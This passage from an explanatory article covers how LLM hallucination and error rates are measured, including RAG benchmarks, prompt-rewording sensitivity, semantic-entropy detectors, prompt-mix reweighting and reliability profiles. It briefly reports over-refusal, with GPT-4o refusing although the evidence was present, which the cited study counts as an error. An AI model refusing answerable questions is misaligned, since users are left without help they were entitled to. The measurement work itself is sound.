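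Their benchmark is synthetic. They introduced errors into exactly half of its 808 dialogues by having GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash alter correct answers, by swapping the documents, or by inserting a refusal. They then let both models freely answer 404 of the benchmark's questions, and another model found errors in 282 of the 808 responses. Finally, they analysed a field test of a financial company's deployed chatbot, in which experts confirmed 224 hallucinations.

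| Share of the errors | Synthetic | Free answers | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| contradicts the documents or the conversation | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| adds unsupported claims | 19% | 5% | 37% |
| does not address the question | 19% | 1% | 9% |
| answers although the evidence is missing | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| refuses although the evidence is there | 13% | 67% | 5% |

Cho and colleagues count an unjustified refusal as a hallucination, which is broader than the usual definition. This choice reverses the ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini. When these refusals are included, GPT-4o erred on 53% of the questions and Gemini on 17%. Without them, the rates were 7% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini.

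In the field test, human assessors reviewed 2,265 responses and flagged 960 for some kind of error, including outdated documents and answers that needed trimming. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, or 51.6%. Cho and colleagues applied that share to all 960:

960 × 0.516 / 2,265 ≈ 21.9%

This figure comes from a working service, so it is closer to what users experience than any benchmark score. But it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the 434 responses experts inspected were typical of the 960 that were flagged. If experts looked at the worst cases first, the true rate would be lower. The 224 confirmed hallucinations alone make up 9.9% of all responses, and if every uninspected flagged response was also a hallucination, the rate would be 33.1%. The second assumption is that the 1,305 unflagged responses contained no hallucinations.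 If 5% of them did, the estimate would rise from 21.9% to 24.8%.

Leaving out the 11 unjustified refusals would lower the error rate from 21.9% to about 20.8%. Cho and colleagues note that the mix of errors may change with the service's settings, so another bank could not assume its own rate is 21.9%.

### Accurate models with high hallucination rates

A model can answer more questions correctly than its competitors and still be more likely to invent an answer when it lacks the right one. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures the two rates separately. A program wrote the test's difficult questions from source texts, and people reviewed them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

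The hallucination rate is again the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). About 12% of its responses were therefore wrong, out of the 21% that were not correct, so the most accurate model has a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and the small model LFM3-1.7B is close behind at 8%.

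The 57%, like the 86% for GPT-5.5, covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so each model's rate is based on a different set of questions. A user who wants to know how often an answer will be false needs the 12%, which applies only to questions as hard as these.

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis states that most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. For example, suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,200 wrongly, and leaves 1,200 unanswered. If the tester removes 1,000 of the questions it got right, the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 52% and its net score from 40 to 28. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is calculated only from the wrong and unanswered questions.

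Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on the original 6,000 questions, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. The difference between these scores and those of Fable 5.2 reflects changes in both the model and the questions. The revision made the test harder for most models, so the rise in net score from 43 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

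Scores did carry over between the public and private questions within version 1.1. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets and an average difference of 0.2 points.

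## Whether rewording the same questions changes the errors

Users rarely phrase a question exactly as a benchmark does, so a measured error rate helps them only if it holds when the wording changes. Rewording can shift the average error rate. It can also change which questions the model gets wrong even when the average barely changes, so testers need to measure both.

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It gets 600 right and 200 wrong under any wording, and on the other 200, each wording gives it an independent 50% chance. Its expected error rate is 30%. If a tester rewords the whole test several times, the standard deviation of the error rate is only

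√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 points, so wording seems not to matter. But between any two versions of the test, the model's result will change on about 100 questions.

### Early reports of large swings

The first large studies found that the average itself could change substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested ten prompt layouts for each of 53 tasks, varying only formatting such as capitalization, spacing and the symbols that separate a passage from its question. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported gap, for the open-weight model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

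*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 rewordings of the instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

These figures depend partly on how many wordings researchers tried, because the gap between the best and worst can grow but not shrink as they add more. Most users will write something in between. Mizrahi and colleagues also scored each instruction on only 100 examples, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

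A more serious problem is how the two studies decided what a model's answer was. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, instead of having it write an answer. On BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched the expected text exactly.

### How much of the swing came from the grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether such scoring rules had exaggerated the effect of rewording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, always taking the most likely token. The templates varied the instruction, the labels on the answer options and how the prompt asked for a response.

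Multiple-choice tests usually use likelihood scoring. The program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and counts the highest as the model's choice. If a new template makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", all four letters have tiny probabilities, and which one ranks highest may have little to do with the answer the model would have written. Hua and colleagues compared likelihood scoring with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked whether the written answer matched the correct one.

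The difference was largest for Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, on the science test ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy across templates ranged from 25%, about chance with four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Rankings also became steadier with the judge, though less so on hard questions. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. The published GPQA Diamond figure with the judge is 0.90, but it is not directly comparable because it includes three commercial models that likelihood scoring could not cover.

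Rule-based graders can also avoid the problem. On the mathematics test MATH, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings about as stable as the language model judge's. The large swings came from rules too rigid to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

To check the judge, people marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their labels also show how often answers to the same question stayed right or wrong across templates.

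| Test | Model | Same result under all 12 templates | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.77 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.73 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.79 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.67 |
| all six | both | 73% | 0.81 |

For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened for nearly half of the questions. Hua and colleagues still interpret the other 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

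With 12 templates, a question has many chances to change, so the 27% overstates what a single rewording does. Fleiss' kappa gives a better idea of that. It measures agreement between templates on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. For right-or-wrong results, the share of questions on which two randomly chosen templates disagree is

D = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

where κ is kappa and p is the share of correct answers. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, a kappa of 0.81 means that two templates disagree on at most about 9% of questions. A user who rewords one of these questions once will therefore usually get the same result, right or wrong.

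### The same score with different answers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied the answers to individual questions directly, using 16 models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They call it prompt multiplicity when equivalent prompts lead a model to choose different answers to the same question. They measure it in two ways:

- Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt produce different choices.
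- Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same choice on a given question.

If a model picks option A for 18 of 20 versions of a question and option B for the other two, the question counts fully towards ambiguity, but its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ganesh and colleagues classify a question as prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, so they would treat this one as stable. Ambiguity also rises with the number of versions. If each version has an independent 5% chance of producing a different choice, the choice will change at least once for about 40% of questions with ten versions and 64% with 20.

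The table gives their results for two models, with the standard deviation of accuracy across versions.

| Benchmark and what changed | Llama2-13B-Chat: accuracy | Ambiguity | Llama3-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: order of six worked examples, 50 versions | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 22% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17% |
| Wiki-FACTOR: paraphrase, 10 versions | 50.3% ± 1.1 | 47% | 48.4% ± 1.2 | 42% |
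| Med-HALT: order of the answer options, 20 versions | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 61% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31% |

On the medical test Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy hardly changed, but the model changed its answer on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate but changed its answer only half as often.

The kind of error also differed between benchmarks. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, were prompt-agnostic. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, answers more often seemed to be guesses, especially when they were numbers. The same model chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 as the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, depending on the order of the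 options.

The 60% figure makes these results look like stronger evidence about rewording than they are. The wording of the Med-HALT questions stayed the same, and only the positions of the options changed. Ambiguity also includes changes from one wrong option to another, which don't affect the error rate. The models are old, and Ganesh and colleagues chose each answer by likelihood, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues found unreliable. They also didn't check whether the automatic paraphrases of Wiki-FACTOR kept the original meaning.

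The human labels collected by Hua and colleagues avoid most of these problems, because people judged written answers and recorded only whether they were correct. The label changed for 27% of the questions in that sample, which is much lower than 60% but still supports the conclusion that a stable average does not mean the model keeps making the same mistakes.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases in newer models

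More recent evidence comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

- word-level changes, such as typos, missing short words, split words and extra spaces
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

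A model judge checked 2,400 examples of the word-level changes most likely to alter the meaning and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. The next table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
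| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing had little effect on the average for any of these models except GPT-5. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding, including one that only added spaces around punctuation, so its loss may have little to do with wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may also make questions easier by standardising the language. If so, users' own rewordings could lower scores more.

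Typos and stray spaces lowered every model's scores, but by default the test gave each word a 50% chance of receiving a typo, far more than most people make. On the programming test HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%, because the model copied the broken words into its code. One answer contained the variable name "numbe r", so the code could not run.

The study's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, matches Llama-3.1-8B's result with five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. Some of that loss probably came from the scoring program, which accepted an answer only inside a particular tag. In a version of the test with worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered this model's accuracy to 11%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many responses contained no answer the program could read.

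Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in whether answers were correct into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly and versions account for half of the variance, it will get only one of two versions of a question right about 19% of the time.

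These shares are upper limits on the effect of the changes, because each version ran only once, so they also include run-to-run variation. They also depend on the mix of changes, and harsher changes would raise them. The kappa values from Hua and colleagues can be converted to the same scale, since 1 − κ is the share of variance between templates. That share was 21% to 33%, depending on the benchmark, for templates without typos or padding.

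Reasoning before answering helped only slightly. Under the most harmful word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without it.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also tested whether averages hold under paraphrase, although it measured how often models favoured one party in a decision rather than how often they were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or the constraints of the task. On the 262 remaining rewrites, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in average behaviour.

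### Errors that survive rewording

Errors that persist however a question is worded are probably harder to fix than errors that rewording removes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separate the two by retrying each wrongly answered question with up to 30 paraphrases, along with different instructions and temperatures. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. If none does but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

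About ten paraphrases were usually enough, since their labels agreed well with those from all 30 (kappa of about 0.8). The labels are still provisional, because another wording might produce the right answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion. The reverse cannot happen, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of errors that no wording would correct.

One right answer among many attempts may also be luck. A model that guesses a birthday at random has an 8% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts, but a model that guesses between two options will almost certainly be right at least once. When a question has few possible answers, a lucky guess can therefore be counted as knowledge that the first wording didn't bring out.

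The distinction was still useful in practice. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and found that the correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, even with external knowledge.

Researchers can also search for a wording that makes a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to write such paraphrases while keeping the question's meaning. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still failed on some questions when the search could pick the worst of several paraphrases. Like other provoked errors, these provide little evidence of the error rate in ordinary use.

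Repeating one wording does not reveal these problems. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to select important genes from the same experimental data. Each prompt gave highly stable results across runs, but two prompts with similar meanings led to different selections. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may have been a reasonable response to the instructions. Even so, a user who ran only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that the steady results depended on the phrasing.

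### Detecting errors from disagreement

Many methods for detecting hallucinations rely on variation between runs. The best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed to find answers that are wrong and arbitrary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, although the prompt is identical.

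The method samples several answers to one prompt, ten in most of their experiments. It then groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France, and a language model makes that judgement. The entropy of the groups is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights the answers by the model's own probabilities, but this simpler one performs about as well. If six of ten answers say G12C and four say G12D, H is about 0.67. If all ten agree, H is 0. A high value warns the user that the answer may be arbitrary.

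Grouping answers by meaning matters because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy got 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on the exact words. Grouping can also cause false alarms, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and led the detector to flag a correct answer.

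The method cannot detect when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because ten matching wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just as ten matching right answers do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claims to arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, but Kim and colleagues later used that word for errors that persist.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this limitation matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers per question in addition to the model's most likely answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which gives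 them higher entropy than errors that never vary.

Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A method that looks for disagreement therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

A second model helped to detect self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The much higher figure of 60% in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the answering model's internal activations, then added a second model's activations. For Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on the science questions, the addition raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.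 The classifier needs labelled examples and access to the models' internals, which users of commercial systems usually don't have.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes detectors that combine two signals from a single model, semantic entropy and token probabilities, and reports that consistently confident hallucinations remain difficult to identify.

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether detectors respond more to consistency across prompts than to correctness. They used four simpler detectors, including one that asks the model whether its own answer is correct, but did not test semantic entropy. For each of the 16 models, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, then those of prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. Using four detectors on three benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind.

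The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors were persistent, all four detectors separated consistent from inconsistent answers, but none separated right from wrong. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. That is too strong as a general rule, because the scores often did carry some information about correctness on the other two benchmarks. The tests compare averages for whole models, so they do not show how well a detector would sort individual answers.

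A low warning rate from these detectors therefore does not show that a model's error rate is low on new prompts. If the new prompts contain more popular misconceptions, the error rate can rise while the number of warnings stays the same.

### What retrieval changes

Correcting persistent errors often requires outside information, which many systems supply by searching for documents and adding them to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tested this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, on Wiki-FACTOR and the fact-checking benchmark FEVER. The search program matched words in the prompt against Wikipedia. They ran the search and the model on ten paraphrases of each question.

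Retrieval reduced errors overall, and many more questions received the correct answer under nearly every wording. But some questions that had been consistently wrong became inconsistent, because different paraphrases led the search to different documents. In one example, a model without retrieval repeatedly gave 1992 as the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired. With retrieval, some paraphrases found a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model gave that answer. Other paraphrases did not find the document, and the model still answered 1992. Its self-consistency on that question fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

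For Llama3-8B-Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved document on 73% of the questions with inconsistent answers, compared with 27% of those with consistently correct ones. On FEVER the figures were 93% and 88%, so a change of document did not always change the answer. Rewording is bound to affect a search program that matches words. One that compares meanings might retrieve documents more consistently, but Ganesh and colleagues did not test one.

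With retrieval, the wording of a question affects both what the model reads and how it answers. A tester who uses one wording per question therefore needs wordings like those users type, including short and careless ones. Rewording also becomes a better check for users, because a second search may find the right page and remove an error that the model would repeat every time without retrieval.

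## Recalculating an error rate for a different mix of prompts

A new group of users may ask different kinds of questions as well as phrase them differently. The change in mix can alter the overall error rate even if the model's error rate on each kind stays the same. A tester who knows those error rates and how often the new users will ask each kind of question can calculate the new overall rate without running the model again.

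### Weighting each prompt by its new frequency

Let P_old(x) be the share of prompt x in the test's prompt distribution and P_new(x) its share in the new one. The new error rate is

R_new = Σₓ P_new(x) q(x) = Σₓ P_old(x) w(x) q(x), with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

R_new is an average over the test prompts that weights each prompt by w(x). A prompt that is twice as common among the new users counts double.

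Exact prompts rarely repeat, so testers group prompts into types and weight each type by its share of the mix. The error rates and shares in this example are invented.

| Type of question | Error rate | Share in the test | Share among new users | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common facts | 1% | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| rare facts | 30% | 15% | 40% | 2.67 |
| false premise | 50% | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| **all questions** | | **7.8%** | **22.4%** | |

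For the same model, the first total is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.8, and the second is 0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × 30 + 0.20 × 50 = 22.4.

With 10,000 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval around the 7.8% error rate extends only about half a percentage point either way. That interval applies only to the old mix of prompts, so it can't be used to predict the 22.4% error rate on the new mix.

The recalculated rate is less precise than the original. The test contained only 500 false-premise questions, and each now counts four times, so the interval around 22.4% is about 1.3 points either way. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, n divided by the average of w(x)², which here is 10,000 / 2.07, or about 4,800 prompts. If the test had included only ten false-premise questions, each would have a weight of 200, and those ten alone would add about six points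 of uncertainty either way.

A tester who knows the new mix in advance can avoid this by asking more of the questions that matter most. Splitting the same 10,000 prompts into about 1,200 common facts, 5,700 rare facts and 3,100 false premises would narrow the interval to 0.6 points either way.

### What has to stay the same

The 22.4% is correct only if the test covered every type in the new mix, each type's average error rate is the same for the new users, and the new shares are right.

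Statisticians call the second condition covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the behaviour for a given kind of input does not. The deployment-weighted scores in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) depend on this assumption. The assumption can fail even when every prompt has the right label. If the new users ask about rare facts that are more obscure than those in the test, and the model gets 45% of them wrong instead of 30%, the overall error rate is 28.4%.

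Mistakes in the shares matter most when the types of prompt have very different error rates. Each percentage point that moves from common facts to false premises adds 0.49 points to the overall rate, so a ten-point mistake adds nearly five. Taking the shares from public collections of prompts is risky. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), programming and software development account for about 30% of the prompts in a dataset from LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, because developers use the site heavily. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared benchmark questions with real conversations and found that the benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations.

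### Prompts the test did not cover

Suppose a share m of the new prompts belongs to types that the test left out. The model might get all of them right or all of them wrong. If R_c is the recalculated rate on the covered types, then

(1 − m) R_c ≤ R_new ≤ (1 − m) R_c + m

The band has width m, the share of new prompts that are of unknown types. If m is 10% and R_c, the error rate on the covered types, is 7.8%, the new rate lies between 7.0% and 17.0%. Testing more prompts of the covered types would make R_c more precise but could not narrow the band.

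In the extreme case, a test result gives no information about the failure rate for new users. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a model whose harmful answers all fall in one region of prompts. If test prompts almost never come from that region and users' prompts almost always do, the model can pass the test without a failure and still have a failure rate close to 100% for users. A tester can rule this out only by assuming some link between the distributions of test prompts and user prompts.

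Kaur also compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries. This is unsurprising because the benchmarks imitate attackers, who are a minority of users. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks, for which no large public collection seems to exist. Text similarity also doesn't measure how much the error rates differ.

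A tester who can compare the two distributions but doesn't know q(x) can still limit the difference in error rates. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σₓ |P_new(x) − P_old(x)|

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes d as the largest possible difference in expected value over all functions with values between 0 and 1. The per-prompt error probability q(x) is such a function, so two error rates can differ by at most d. In the example with three types, d is ½ × (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40, so the rates could differ by up to 40 percentage points. The difference would be that large if the model were always right on common facts and always wrong on the rest, because its error rate would rise from 20% to 60%. If the tester knows that every type's error rate is between 1% and 50%, the limit falls to 0.49 × 40 = 19.6 points. The actual difference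 is 14.6 points.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distance for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. When users' tasks change over time, the paper subtracts the accumulated distance from the guaranteed improvement.

The distance d depends on how finely the tester divides the prompts. Merging prompts into types ignores differences within each type, so it can lower d but never raise it. If prompts are compared by exact wording, two groups of users may have almost none in common. Then d is close to 1, and the bound allows almost any difference in error rates.

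### Operational profiles and failure on demand

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines the operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In an example from Musa's 1999 slides, 18% of a telephone system's operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered calls of the same kind and 15% are fax calls. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines statistical testing as drawing test cases at random with the probabilities they would have in actual use, so the results need no reweighting.

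For systems that act only when something calls on them, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers use the probability of failure on demand:

PFD = Σₓ P_op(x) F(x)

Here P_op is the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on demand x and 0 if it works. The PFD is the combined share of the demands on which the program fails, though the international safety standard IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures. Replacing F(x) with q(x) gives the error rate R of a language model over the same profile.

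The profile also determines how long a user can expect to go without a failure. If the next n prompts are independent draws from the profile, the model's chance of answering all of them correctly is (1 − R)ⁿ. For ten prompts, this is 44% when the error rate R is 7.8% and 8% when R is 22.4%.

Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a cautious upper bound on that probability for a system whose operational profile differs from the one used in testing. Testers can use it to carry over results they already have.

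### From coin tosses to language models

In November, Zhao (2026) argued in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that developers should apply this tradition to language models. On this view, a model's reliability is defined only for particular users under stated conditions.

Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will encounter them. In a classic study of IBM software, Adams found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Most benchmarks resemble tests that look for faults, because their designers choose difficult questions. Zhao points out that benchmark results can still contribute to a reliability estimate if the tester knows how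 the questions were sampled and reweights the results accordingly, but reweighting can't replace observations from kinds of use that nobody tested.

The paper lists ten matters an assessor has to settle and compares them across five systems: a coin, safety software, an image classifier, a self-driving car and a language model service. The table gives three of the five columns in shortened form.

| To settle | Coin | Self-driving car | Language model service |
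|---|---|---|---|
| claim | chance of heads | crashes per trip or mile | failures per task or conversation |
| unit | one toss | a trip or a distance | a task, perhaps with several turns |
| failure and severity | tails | crash, near miss, unsafe manoeuvre | anything from awkward wording to wrong advice |
| how to detect it | look | vehicle data and expert review | rules, people or models, which may disagree |
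| random process | independent yes/no results | events per trip or mile | yes/no results, degrees of failure, or states that carry over |
| dependence | none if tosses are separate | neighbouring miles share roads and weather | answers share users, documents and earlier turns |
| operational profile | the way of tossing | routes, weather, traffic | topics, languages, users, histories |
| variation within a demand | usually none | slightly different speeds and positions | wording, format, order of the context |
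| uncertainty | binomial interval | also simulation and reporting | also the grader, the profile and the wording |
| how long the claim lasts | while the coin and toss stay the same | until software, maps or traffic change | until the model, instructions, search or users change |

For safety software, a specification settles what counts as a failure, and if testers reset the system between demands drawn from its profile, the results behave much like coin tosses. With a classifier, the reference labels may be wrong and the test images may include near-duplicates. Zhao accepts that none of the ten problems is unique to language models. Language models are harder to assess because so many of the problems occur together.

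The row on variation within a demand connects the profile to the effects of rewording. A profile might record how often customers ask about a late refund without recording how they phrase it. If K(x given d) is the share of users with demand d who phrase it as x, then

R = Σ P(d) Σ K(x given d) q(x)

where the first sum runs over demands and the second over phrasings. Suppose a model gets a refund question wrong 5% of the time when the wording is tidy and 15% when it is hurried. A test that uses only tidy wording gives 5%, but if 60% of customers are in a hurry, the rate for this demand is 11%. A test on randomly chosen real messages already includes this variation, and Zhao warns against counting it a second time.

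Zhao's main example is a chatbot that answers billing disputes. Its operator will accept it only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. In a test, the failure rate was 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the operator should not accept it yet, even though the true rate may well be below the limit. By the usual approximation, a test of about 400 independent conversations would give that bound, and the operator would need about 1,000 with the same failure rate to lower it to 2.5%.

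These numbers are hypothetical, and the paper offers a research plan. Zhao says that nobody has yet validated the whole framework or shown that its profiles would predict failures in real use.

### Combining a profile with uncertain prior beliefs

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, including Zhao, make a more specific proposal in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). They divide tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Their method, HIP-LLM, needs the number of tasks and correct answers in each subdomain, the operational profile, and a range of prior beliefs about the model.

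Let θ be the model's chance of success in one subdomain. The method assumes that the values of θ within a domain scatter around a shared average μ, with a parameter ν that controls how closely they cluster. For given μ and ν, a subdomain with C correct answers out of N has an expected success rate of

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The prior therefore works like ν extra tasks with a success rate of μ. Suppose μ is 0.85 and ν is 50. If the model got 12 of 20 tasks right, the estimate is 78%, compared with the observed 60%. If it got 1,200 of 2,000 right, the estimate is 61%. The more data a subdomain has, the less its estimate depends on neighbouring subdomains.

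In practice μ and ν are also unknown, so they have their own prior distributions, Beta(a, b) for μ and Gamma(c, d) for ν. The assessor gives a range for each of these four parameters instead of one value. The program repeats the calculation for many combinations and reports the lowest and highest results, called an envelope. The ranges need to be chosen carefully because some combinations can contradict what the assessor believes. For an assessor who expects success rates between 0.8 and 0.9, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest an a from 8 to 18 and a b from 2 to 4. The mean of μ is a / (a + b), so an a of 8 and a b of 4 give a mean of 0.67, far below the rates the assessor expects.

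The last step multiplies each subdomain's success rate by its share in the profile and adds the results, which is the reweighting formula again. To get the chance of n successes in a row, the program raises the total to the power n. This calculation assumes that every task starts in a new chat, so it does not apply to long conversations or to agents that carry information from one task to the next.

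Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models with two coding tests and two reading tests. On the reading tests, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of BoolQ's yes/no questions correctly but 55.2% of RACE-H's multiple-choice ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Weighting these scores by three assumed profiles gives the following error rates.

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
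|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

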